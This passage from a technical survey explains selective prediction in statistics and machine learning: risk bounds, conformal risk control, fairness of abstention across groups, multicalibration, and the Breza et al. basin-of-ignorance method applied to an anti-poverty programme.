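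Ranking is harder when the answer is free text. A captioning model has no fixed list of possible answers, so it has no highest class probability to rank by. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Leveraging Data to Say No* with Memory Augmented Plug-and-Play Selective Prediction. They start from CLIP, a separate model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers, which should be similar when an image and a text match. A simple score is the similarity between the image and the proposed caption. But equivalent images and captions can have quite different representations, and a similarity that indicates a good match for one subject may indicate a poor one for another.

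The method reduces the first fault by retrieving similar images from a collection of captioned pictures and averaging the representations of their captions, which gives a steadier guide to what the right caption should look like. It reduces the second by comparing the proposed caption's score with the scores of plausible but wrong alternatives. Sarkar and colleagues report that the method improves selective prediction over plain similarity in captioning, matching images to texts, and distinguishing similar classes. It works with any captioning model and requires no training, but it needs a suitable collection of captioned pictures, and data from the intended field usually help. An engineer would still need labelled cases to set the threshold.

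### How many clean cases prove a low error rate?

Suppose an engineer fixes a threshold, applies it to labelled cases, and finds no errors among the 300 that the system answers. The true error rate on answered cases, or selective risk, may still be above zero. If it were b, the chance of 300 correct answers would be (1 − b)^300, which equals 0.05 when b = 0.0099. A higher rate would produce no errors less than 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the selective risk is at most about 1%.

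When there are k errors in m answered cases, the upper bound is the value of b at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors equals δ, the accepted chance that the bound is wrong:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. With 3 errors in 300 answers and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.6%, while the observed rate is 1%.

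This calculation assumes that the engineer chose the threshold before looking at the outcomes. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best may have picked one that did well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method searches by repeatedly halving the range of candidate thresholds, and divides δ by the number of steps to account for this. With 500 labelled cases, the search takes 9 steps, which raises the bound for 300 clean answers from 1.0% to 1.7%.

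Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ at 0.001 and the target error rate at 1%. Using about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, they obtained a threshold with an error bound of 0.99%. On separate test images, that threshold gave a 0.9% error rate at 79% coverage, which is the result in the earlier risk-coverage example.

Gogulapati checked far more rules, 315, to compare every score, threshold and calibration set size under one guarantee. With the highest class probability as the score and a 5% target, the chosen rule answered 845 of the 1,000 calibration images and got 15 wrong. The upper bound on its error rate was 4.04%, but would have been about 2.7% for a single rule fixed in advance. Its error rate on the test images was 2.06%.

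When labels are scarce, a strict guarantee forces a system to abstain more often. Under Gogulapati's correction, a rule needs at least 171 answered cases to meet the 5% target, even if it makes no errors. With 250 calibration images, the highest class probability and entropy each met the target at a coverage of about 71%. Distance and the three-part selector failed at every threshold, so a system using either would have had to abstain on every image. A poor score reduces coverage both because it lets more errors through at a given coverage and because each error raises the bound.

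### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction from sets of possible outcomes to other kinds of loss. Suppose the loss is 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. For each threshold, the engineer adds 1 to the total loss on n calibration cases and divides by n + 1. The method then picks the lowest threshold for which the result is within the target at that threshold and every higher one.

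With 999 calibration cases and a 3% target, the threshold can allow at most 29 wrong answers, because (29 + 1)/1,000 = 0.03. The extra 1 is the next case, counted as a wrong answer. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 cases in the combined set, its expected loss is no higher than the average loss across that set.

This limits errors as a share of all cases, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only 500 of the 999 cases, 29 errors amount to a selective risk, or error rate among answered cases, of 5.8%. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend limiting errors as a share of all cases when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and limiting selective risk when every answer people use must be reliable.

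Selective risk is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong and a higher threshold removes 10 correct ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard theorem therefore does not apply directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already shown that the original method can miss its target by almost any amount when a loss can rise as the rule becomes more cautious.

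Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, fixes this with a correction for instability, which is how much the risk changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. If the score ranks cases well, a single case barely moves the threshold and the correction is small. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without it and slightly above with it. Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling the calibration data and leaves proving that this is reliable to future work.

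Bai and Jin use another method that also handles losses between 0 and 1, such as the size of a forecasting error. They use the calibration cases to compute a number E for each new case, such that E times the unknown loss is at most 1 on average. If the system answers only when E is at least 1/α, the loss from its answers, averaged over all cases, including those where it withholds an answer, is at most α. A related procedure controls the average loss per answer.

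Conformal risk control limits the chosen rule's true error rate on average over the calibration samples that an engineer might draw. The binomial bound limits it for at least 95% of those samples. An average of 5% could mean that half the samples lead to rules with a 3% error rate and half to rules with 7%. A hospital that calibrates once gets only one of these rules, so it has reason to prefer the binomial guarantee, although this usually lowers coverage. In the ImageNet test, a method with that kind of guarantee was the most cautious of the three that Angelopoulos compared.

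### Why the guarantee belongs to one mixture of cases

The conformal proofs assume that the calibration cases and the future cases are exchangeable. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering of the cases. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable, and the binomial bound assumes draws of this kind. Last year's patients and this year's are not exchangeable if treatment has improved in between.

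Choosing which cases to use can also break exchangeability. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) deals with this by requiring a selection rule that treats calibration and future cases alike, whatever their order. If doctors request a confirmatory test mainly for difficult cases, a hospital that calibrated only on patients who had the test would violate exchangeability.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across settings. If v_s is the share of answered cases that come from setting s, and r_s is the error rate on them, the threshold limits the sum of v_s × r_s. Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 calibration cases from hospitals A and B in their original proportions and finds the 100 errors shown in the earlier table. If the system answers every case, the binomial upper bound on its error rate is about 11.7%, which meets a 12% target. The guarantee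 is correct for the combined population, yet 30% of the answers in hospital B are wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about subgroups in general. A guarantee for each group requires a separate check.

If B's share of cases grows to 50%, as in the earlier example of shift, the weights v_s change and the error rate, at 17.5%, exceeds the 12% target. The same can happen in practice, and Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, advise engineers to split calibration data by the unit where the system will operate. The calibration data contain no cases from hospital C, so its error rate r_s was not part of the sum that the threshold was set to limit.

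## Checking the rule separately for each population

In the two-hospital example, a system can meet its overall error target while 30% of its answers in hospital B are wrong. Raising the threshold, so that the system answers only the cases where its confidence is highest, usually raises average accuracy but can lower accuracy for a particular group.

### How abstaining can lower a group's accuracy

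Suppose a model detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, so most training images that show fluid also show a tube, and the model has learned to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then misses fluid in patients who have no tube, often with high confidence. The numbers below are invented.

| | Cases | Right at full coverage | Answered above the threshold | Right among those answered |
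|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid but no tube | 100 | 40 (40%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 810 (90%) | 600 | 594 (99%) |
| All | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 640 | 606 (95%) |

The threshold raises average accuracy from 85% to 95%. But for patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet, it lowers accuracy from 40% to 30%.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in five datasets where a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. They grouped examples by their combination of answer and cue, and tracked the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

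| Dataset | Examples | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photos | Hair colour | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
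| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The gap between them therefore grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain these results using the margin. They rescale confidence so that 0 means a coin flip, then define the margin as the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. This is different from the gap between the top two probabilities. A threshold of 1 removes every case with a margin between −1 and 1, leaving confident right answers above 1 and confident errors below −1.

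If a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre of 1.5, this cut raises accuracy from 93% at full coverage to 99%. If the centre is −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because more of the curve lies below −1 than above 1. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric distributions with a property that bell curves share, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if at least half the answers are right at full coverage, and never raises it otherwise.

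A group with accuracy above 50% can still fall further behind the others. The researchers compared real classifiers with a hypothetical system that gives the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but picks them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst groups. For a classifier to match the hypothetical system at every threshold, a worst group with four times the error rate of the others would need at least four times their density of cases at a margin of zero, where abstention begins. In simulations, groups rarely met this condition.

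As a remedy, they tested training the model to minimise its loss on the worst-performing group, which requires group labels during training. This made accuracy at full coverage more equal across groups, and the worst group's accuracy then rose as coverage fell. They left open whether it is fair for groups to have different coverage.

### What later studies found

Researchers have since found similar problems in datasets that were not chosen for their misleading cues. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) examined income predictions. When the model abstained on uncertain cases, its false negative rate (the share of high earners it missed) fell only for white men and rose for other groups. The largest gap, between white men and black women, reached 40 percentage points, which was wider than when the model answered every case.

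*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. It measured how well a model ranks patients with a condition above patients without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main model scored 0.739 on all patients but averaged 0.705 across levels of coverage (the share of cases a model answers), so abstaining made it worse. The cause was poor calibration on individual conditions, especially rare ones, which the pooled calibration error did not show. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average across coverage levels to 0.764 but more than doubled the pooled calibration error, so an engineer who chose between the two models by that error would have picked the worse one for abstention.

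Abstention rates can be similar across one set of groups and differ across another. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how pupils will answer questions, with a target abstention rate of 20%. The actual rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but it rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

Changing the confidence score can even out coverage, but the resulting increase in errors varies. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, proved that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group. They tested three models that match images to text, with a target coverage of 80%. On Waterbirds, when the score was the gap between the top two class scores, the group answered least often had coverage 13 to 22 points below the average. Using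 the top class score alone cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points and raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in six contexts, the same change raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points. For one model, it did no better than adding random noise to the original score, which also evens out coverage by making the score less informative.

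### What to equalise

An auditor could ask for equal calibration, equal coverage or equal selective risk across groups. These demands can conflict even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

Suppose the scores are calibrated within two age groups of 100 patients each. Among the younger patients, 80 have a confidence score of 0.95, 10 have 0.90 and 10 have 0.70. Among the older patients, the corresponding counts are 20, 40 and 40.

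| Rule | Younger: answered | Younger: error rate | Older: answered | Older: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.90 | 90 | 5.6% | 60 | 8.3% |
| Equal coverage of 90% | 90 | 5.6% | 90 | 15.6% |
| Equal selective risk of 5% | 80 | 5.0% | 20 | 5.0% |
| Both equal | 20 | 5.0% | 20 | 5.0% |

Equalising coverage nearly doubles the error rate for older patients, and equalising selective risk takes away two-thirds of their answers. The last rule equalises everything, but only by withholding from younger patients 60 answers that are 95% likely to be right, which doesn't help older patients.

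For any abstention penalty between 0.10 and 0.30 that applies to both groups, Chow's rule gives a single threshold of 0.90. This threshold treats two patients with the same chance of an error alike and has the lowest total loss. Calibration within each group is therefore the natural first requirement. Someone may still prefer equal coverage or equal risk, but the table shows how much either would add to the total loss.

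Calibration is even harder to combine with equal scores for people in different groups who have the same outcome. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecast that gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecast is calibrated in both. But on sunny days, the forecast chance of rain was four times as high in the first city as in the second. According to *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, the same conflict arises in hospitals, where a model cannot satisfy both demands when groups have different admission rates.

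### A threshold for each group

An engineer can control selective risk within each group by setting a separate threshold on that group's labelled cases. Choosing the threshold for a new case then requires its group, although a good prediction of the group may be enough. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) tested this with prediction sets instead of abstention. In 30 of 34 comparisons, the share of the worst group's sets that contained the true answer was within 2 percentage points of the same share when groups were known.

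Splitting the data by group leaves fewer cases for setting each threshold. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) set a threshold cautious enough for every group. In its controlled tests, the share of runs that broke the error limit fell from 11–30% to 0–7%. But with a 10% limit, the share of cases the system could answer under its guarantee dropped from 62% to 2%, because each group had few calibration cases and the hardest group determined the result.

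Whether separate thresholds are worth this loss depends on how well a pooled threshold does. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) compared the two on 13,859 items that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Of these items, 49% were correct. Separate thresholds for items grouped by how clearly they matched text on the receipt let the system answer more of them under a guarantee. The pooled threshold did better on documents where the model was more accurate. The advantage of separate thresholds on receipts also disappeared with two other models, so it is not a general property of receipts.

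### How many labelled cases each group needs

Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that the selective risk in a group is below 5%. By the same calculation as for the 300 clean answers, the group needs at least 59 labelled cases that the system answers, all of them correctly, because 0.95^n first drops below 0.05 at n = 59. For 40 groups, the hospital needs at least 2,360 such cases in total.

Several things push the number higher:

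- **Abstentions:** only answered cases count. If the system answers half of a group's cases, it needs about 118 labelled ones to get 59 answers.
- **Errors:** with one error, the group needs 93 answered cases instead of 59.
- **Many groups at once:** for 95% confidence that all 40 groups meet the limit, the engineer can divide the 5% chance of a mistake by 40. Each group then needs 131 clean answers, or 5,240 in total.
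- **Related cases:** the calculation assumes independent cases. Gurram found that errors cluster within documents, which roughly halved the effective number of cases. Patients who share a doctor or a scanner may cluster in a similar way.

Even a good system will often fail a test that uses the minimum sample of 59 answers. If its true error rate in a group is 2%, it has only about a 30% chance of making no errors, so about 12 of 40 such groups would pass. A failure therefore doesn't show that the group's error rate is above 5%.

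Random sampling also requires many labels when a group is small. If a group makes up 1% of patients, the hospital would have to label about 5,900 answered cases to expect 59 from that group. Deliberately choosing cases from each group requires fewer labels.

### Borrowing strength from larger groups

A compromise is to use a small group's own threshold where the data support one and a larger group's threshold otherwise. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, from July 2026, arranges groups in a tree, for example with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty within each subject. It works as follows:

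1. Divide the accepted chance of a mistake by the number of groups in the tree.
2. Starting with the smallest groups, find the loosest threshold at which the upper bound on the error rate is within the target.
3. Set each larger group's threshold on the cases that the smaller groups within it left unanswered, since these tend to be harder.
4. For a new case, try the smallest group's threshold first, then the larger ones, and abstain if the case passes none.

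If each level of the tree has its own calibration data, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that every threshold meets the error target on the cases it handles. The version in the main tests reused the same data at every level to answer more questions, which weakens the guarantee somewhat. In both versions, an answer that depends on a larger group's threshold has only that group's guarantee. If hospital B had too few cases for its own threshold, the system could answer for its patients using a pooled threshold, and the original problem would return.

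The researchers tested three small language models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with an error target of 10%. They calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. For one of the models, Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the target in 47% of 500 trials. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced this to zero. These difficulty levels came from the model's own confidence score, which exaggerated the problem, but the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials when a different model judged the difficulty.

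With no change in the mix of questions, the hierarchical method reduced violations from 11% of trials to none for Qwen3-4B and from 9% to none for Llama-3.1-8B. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Most of the improvement came from answering less. When the researchers tuned a single threshold to the same coverage, it protected the worst group about as well. An engineer would not know that coverage in advance, so the method is still useful for finding a safe threshold. But on a harder set of questions, two of the three models could not meet the target without abstaining on everything.

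### Multicalibration

A tree of groups cannot represent every overlap between groups such as older patients, women and patients with diabetes. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also notes that researchers typically check fairness only for coarse groups, which leaves differences between smaller subgroups unaddressed.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires calibration in every group from a large collection, including groups that overlap. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every group in the collection and every predicted probability v, the average true probability among the group's members who receive that prediction is within α of v. The formal definition allows exceptions for very small sets. The collection can include any group that a simple rule picks out from the recorded data, such as "over 70, diabetic and on insulin".

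The algorithm finds a group and a predicted value where the predictions are off by more than the tolerance, shifts those predictions towards the observed rate, and repeats. Each shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities overall, so the process ends after a limited number of steps. The corrected model is essentially no less accurate than the original.

Each person counts towards many groups at once, so the number of labelled cases needed grows slowly with the number of groups. The paper's simplest bound on that number is proportional to log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Squaring the number of groups doubles this bound, but halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 64. The paper also derives a better bound.

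If the record names the hospital and each hospital is one of the groups, multicalibration has much the same effect on hospitals A and B as recalibrating each one separately. It does not equalise coverage or selective risk, as the example of the two age groups shows. It also cannot correct predictions for a group that the record doesn't identify or the data don't include.

### When abstaining is a burden

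A system can have a low error rate for a group and still serve it poorly. If it abstains on everyone in the group, it makes no errors and passes any check on selective risk. An auditor therefore also needs to look at coverage and at what happens to people after an abstention.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examined unequal rates of abstention under UK law, using consumer credit and predictions of reoffending as examples. A lender may have less data on people from some groups, so its model is uncertain about them more often. Those applicants wait longer and depend more on an individual loan officer's judgement, even if they are as creditworthy as applicants who get a quick decision. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this is a detriment under the Equality Act 2010 and that a neutral-looking threshold could amount to unlawful discrimination.

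They think showing the uncertain prediction with a warning would be legally safer, but say it is unclear whether this would improve decisions. In medicine, a group with more abstentions could receive less treatment if clinicians miss more needed treatments after an abstention, as they did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

The penalty for abstaining can include the harm caused by waiting for a reviewer, so the model needs less confidence to answer in a group that waits longer. Hiring more reviewers for that group might be better, since it shortens the wait without adding model errors.

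### Feigned uncertainty

An institution could also make its model uncertain on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender lowers the model's confidence in their cases, then sends them through a long review that makes many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the model's accuracy looks normal.

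The researchers built such an attack, called Mirage. It trains the model as usual on most people, but for the targeted group it pushes the probabilities towards an even split while keeping the right answer slightly more likely. In a test on loan data, they targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who were seeking home improvement loans, about 2% of the cases. The model's accuracy in this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after. The attack aimed for a confidence of 0.60, so a threshold above that would exclude most of the group.

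An auditor can detect this because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The proposed audit runs the model on reference cases with known outcomes, groups them by confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, lets the lender prove that it used the real model without revealing how the model works. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but over five minutes for a model that estimated age from photographs of faces.

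The loan attack raised the average calibration error from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. In the targeted confidence range, the error was 11 points, compared with the gap of roughly 34 points that the attack aimed for within the group. The error was probably smaller because other applicants in that range were genuinely uncertain cases. An auditor who suspected this group could check its calibration separately and would see the miscalibration much more clearly.

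A calibration gap does not prove bad intent, since the model in hospital A is underconfident too. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to further investigation. The audit also needs reference cases from the targeted group. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed these cases, and an auditor with none cannot measure the model's calibration in that group.

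## Finding the populations to which the evidence does not extend

Checking a rule group by group works only for groups someone has thought to name. In *Generalizability with ignorance in mind*, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Viviano (2025) search the data for the groups instead. They start with estimated effects for many types of people and look for a few large groups of types that can each share one predicted effect. The types that fit in no group make up the basin of ignorance.

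The paper illustrates this with a physicist who understands gravity and air resistance but has never heard of electromagnetism. The physicist drops objects down tubes of various materials. A simple model predicts nearly all the results, but magnets in some metal tubes hardly accelerate. Averaging the magnets with everything else would give a bad prediction for magnets and a slightly worse one for every other object, so the physicist does better to set the magnets aside and study them.

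### The decision problem

Let τ(x) be the true effect of a policy on type x. The researcher chooses a prediction m(x) from a restricted class, such as functions that take only a few different values. The researcher also chooses a selection function g(x), which is 1 for a prediction and 0 for an abstention. The loss on type x is

g(x) × (m(x) − τ(x))² + (1 − g(x)) × σ²

where σ² is the price of abstaining. For a fixed prediction, this is Chow's rule with a squared error in place of the chance of a wrong answer. If p(x) is the type's share of the population that the policy will reach, the researcher's reward W is minus the average loss:

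W = −Σ p(x) × [g(x) × (m(x) − τ(x))² + (1 − g(x)) × σ²]

The researcher chooses m and g together to maximize W, so types in the basin no longer influence the predictions for the rest. In most of the machine learning methods described earlier, an engineer instead freezes the model and then decides which of its answers to withhold. Breza and colleagues point out that existing methods for studying how effects vary effectively set σ² to infinity, so that abstaining is never worthwhile.

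### An example with four contexts

Suppose researchers try a programme in four contexts of equal size and estimate effects of 0.28, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.90. Each estimate has a sampling variance of 0.0001, or a standard error of 0.01. The penalty for abstaining, σ², is 0.05, and all contexts that get a prediction must get the same one.

| Choice | Shared prediction | Loss from predicting | Loss from abstaining | Total |
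|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all four | 0.45 | 0.0676 | 0 | 0.0676 |
| Put the fourth in the basin | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0126 |
| Abstain on all four | None | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

In the first row, the estimates' average squared distance from 0.45 is 0.0677, and the researcher subtracts the sampling variance from this. In the second row, the three similar contexts add almost nothing, and the fourth adds a quarter of σ².

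Pooling overstates the effect in the first three contexts by about half. It is also worse than abstaining everywhere, so a researcher who could only accept or reject the pooled prediction as a whole would reject it and lose good evidence on three contexts because of the fourth.

The prediction and the contexts to put in the basin have to be chosen together. If σ² = 0.25 and a researcher first fixed the prediction at 0.45, they would keep the fourth context, because its squared error of about 0.20 is below σ². The total loss would stay at 0.0676. Changing the prediction to 0.30 and putting the fourth context in the basin would lower the loss to 0.0626.

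A single context cannot form its own group. If it could, the fourth context would get a prediction of 0.90, exactly its own estimate, and its calculated loss would be 0 − 0.0001, slightly below zero. Any context could pass this way without anyone testing a prediction on a second context. Breza and colleagues therefore require each group to contain a minimum share of the types.

So an effect in the basin may still be known. A planner in the fourth context already has an estimate with a standard error of 0.01, which is far more precise than new evidence with a variance of 0.05, and should use it. The researcher declines only to predict that effect from the other three contexts, or their effects from it.

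Squared error penalises some mistakes that would not change any decision. Breza and colleagues mention another loss, the welfare lost by acting on the prediction. If the programme costs 0.20 per person, in the same units as its effect, adopting it in all four contexts is right and pooling does no harm. If it costs 0.40, a planner using the pooled prediction of 0.45 would adopt it everywhere, with net losses per person of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10 in the first three contexts.

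### What σ² stands for

Suppose that after an abstention someone runs a new study in that context and relies on its estimate alone. If the estimate is unbiased with variance σ², its expected squared error is also σ². Breza and colleagues use this to prove that the average loss above equals the expected squared error of people's final beliefs, whether those come from the researcher's prediction or a new study.

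If a trial treats half of its n participants and the outcome has a variance of 1, the estimated effect has a variance of about 4/n. A σ² of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a trial of 80 people, and 0.005 to a trial of 800. A better follow-up study reduces the loss from abstaining, so the basin can grow.

The variance leaves out the money and time that a study takes. In the first version of the paper, Breza and colleagues defined σ² as the expected loss after abstaining plus the cost of collecting data. The penalty for referring a patient to a doctor has much the same parts. The penalty for abstaining can also differ between types.

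As with Chow's rule, a researcher who cannot set a penalty for abstaining can cap the loss from predicting or set a minimum coverage. Breza and colleagues suggest a cap of 20% of the error from predicting the same mean for everyone. In the four contexts this cap is 0.0135, which permits a shared prediction for the first three but not for all four. Like the limit in conformal risk control, the cap applies to the average loss over the whole population, counting the loss as zero for types in the basin.

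### Estimating the groups from noisy data

The true effects are unknown, so the researcher has to estimate the loss:

1. Estimate the effect for each type without bias, however noisy the result.
2. Estimate the sampling variance of that effect.
3. For a proposed group, take the squared distance between each type's estimate and the group's mean, and subtract the sampling variance.
4. Put the group in the basin if the average result is above σ², and search for the grouping with the lowest total loss.

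In a trial that treats half the people of each type, the first step multiplies each treated person's outcome by 2 and each untreated person's outcome by −2. If a type has one treated person with an outcome of 1.2 and one untreated person with an outcome of 0.9, the two values are 2.4 and −1.8. Their average is 0.3, the difference between the outcomes, but the estimated variance of that average is 4.41. One type's estimate can therefore be almost worthless alone, and the method depends on combining estimates from many types.

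The third step needs the subtraction because noise also moves estimates away from the group's mean. Without the subtraction, a type could look unpredictable just because few people of that type took part. Suppose the fourth context's estimate of 0.90 had a sampling variance of 0.36. Its squared distance from 0.30 is also 0.36, so noise could explain the whole gap, and the method would pool all four contexts.

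The basin therefore contains the types where evidence shows that the shared prediction fails. A type with very little evidence will often stay in a group. It can also distort that group's prediction, because the group's mean weights each type by its share of the population, not by how precisely it is estimated. The noisy 0.90 would still raise the shared prediction to 0.45. Such errors tend to cancel across thousands of types, but four are too few for that.

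Breza and colleagues search over groupings with a decision tree, which divides the types by one characteristic at a time, such as whether a household's consumption is above a certain level. Each final branch, or leaf, either becomes a group with its own predicted effect or joins the basin, where the leaves don't have to resemble one another. For given splits, a leaf joins the basin if the variation between its types exceeds the variation within them by more than σ².

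The researcher limits the depth of the tree and the number of groups so a policymaker can understand the result. If there are more leaves than permitted groups, the algorithm keeps the leaves where a prediction improves most on abstaining and puts the others in the basin. Some types may get no prediction because of the limit on groups, even though their effects are predictable.

Breza and colleagues also sketch a version with many trees, each built on resampled data and a random subset of the characteristics. A type's score is the share of trees that make a prediction for it, which an analyst could use somewhat like a confidence score. They leave a full analysis of this score to future work.

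### The regret guarantee

Regret here compares the estimated rule with the best rule that uses the same kinds of groups and knows the true effects. The theorem limits its average over the samples that a researcher might draw:

expected regret ≤ C × G × √((M + v) × V / N)

N is the number of types, G limits the number of groups, v is the largest sampling variance, and M limits how extreme the estimates can be. V measures how flexibly the tree can draw the basin. It is the largest number of types that the permitted trees can divide between the basin and the rest in every possible way. C depends on the range of the effects, the minimum group size, and how evenly the population is spread over the types.

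Quadrupling the number of types halves the bound, even if the estimate for each type stays just as noisy. If those estimates also become more precise, the bound can shrink almost in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of people.

The theorem assumes that the estimates are independent across types and that the estimated effects and variances are unbiased. The true effects and variances must be bounded, each group must contain a minimum share of the types, and no type can have a weight far above or below the average. The theorem makes no assumption about how effects vary from one type to another. If the pattern is too irregular for a small tree to capture, the best available rule has a large basin, and the estimated rule's performance approaches that of the best available rule.

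A rule can therefore have low regret and high loss. If no permitted group predicts well, a rule that abstains on everyone has zero regret and a loss of σ². The bound also depends on constants that researchers usually don't know, so they can use it to find the rate of improvement but not to tell whether 800 types are enough.

The paper adds a test of whether a simpler grouping does as well as the best one. The test uses half of the observations to build a tree and the other half to compare the losses. An analyst could use it to check whether a tree needs country as a variable.

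### The anti-poverty programme in six countries

Breza and colleagues applied the method to trials of the Graduation programme in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. In 2015, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues had originally pooled the countries and found large positive effects. About 10,100 households had complete records. The outcomes were consumption, food security and assets one year after the programme, each scaled to a variance of 1. The tree could use the country, the household's starting values for those three outcomes, its loans, and whether others in the village received the programme.

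The following results are from the second version of the paper, which treats each household as its own type. The figures given earlier, 796 types and 15%, are from the version titled *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind*, which uses coarser types.

With σ² = 1.5, about 25% of households fell in the basin, most of them better off than the other participants. The share was about 60% among households with above-median consumption and assets, 20% among those with high consumption and low assets, and 10% among those with low consumption and high assets. It ranged from about 10% to 50% across countries.

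The remaining households formed three groups. The first included households in every country except India and Peru, with an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations. The second contained about half of the Indian households, which had the lowest consumption and the largest effects. The third contained about 30% of the Peruvian households, whose consumption was higher and whose effects were close to zero.

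A tree with no basin, by contrast, predicted effects that rose and fell between 0.08 and 0.35 standard deviations among households with fairly similar consumption, and it predicted large effects for some better-off households. A planner using it might have extended the programme to them. Breza and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to extend the programme beyond the very poor should first collect more evidence on richer households.

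Allowing a basin, a group of households for which the tree makes no prediction, reduced the average squared error by up to a little over 30%. This average counts only the households that get a prediction, so a rule can reduce it by leaving out those whose outcomes vary most. In a separate check, the researchers built trees on four-fifths of the sample and tested them on the rest. The tree that made predictions for every household could have significantly larger errors on the basin households than on others.

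There are two reasons for caution about the basin. First, with one household per type, nobody can measure the noise within a type. Breza and colleagues estimated it with a model for each country, and report that it was nearly constant and that assuming a constant variance gave similar results. But if consumption and assets vary more among richer households and the model did not capture this, the method would attribute the extra variation to unpredictable effects. Second, some basin households combined very high consumption with very few assets, which the researchers think may be due to data-entry errors.

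Second, the σ² of 1.5 does not correspond to a realistic follow-up study, because with an outcome variance of 1 it implies a new trial of fewer than ten people. Breza and colleagues chose 1.5 because it put a small but noticeable share of households in the basin. At 5.5 the basin was empty. They recommend reporting results at several values of σ², along with the share of people left out and the prediction error at each.

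### How 4% of cases can distort the rest

Breza and colleagues used a simulation to test more directly whether leaving some people out improves predictions for everyone else. They gave 96% of the simulated sample the effects predicted by a simple tree fitted to the real data. The other 4%, a small set of households in Peru, got effects drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. They then measured errors only on the 96%.

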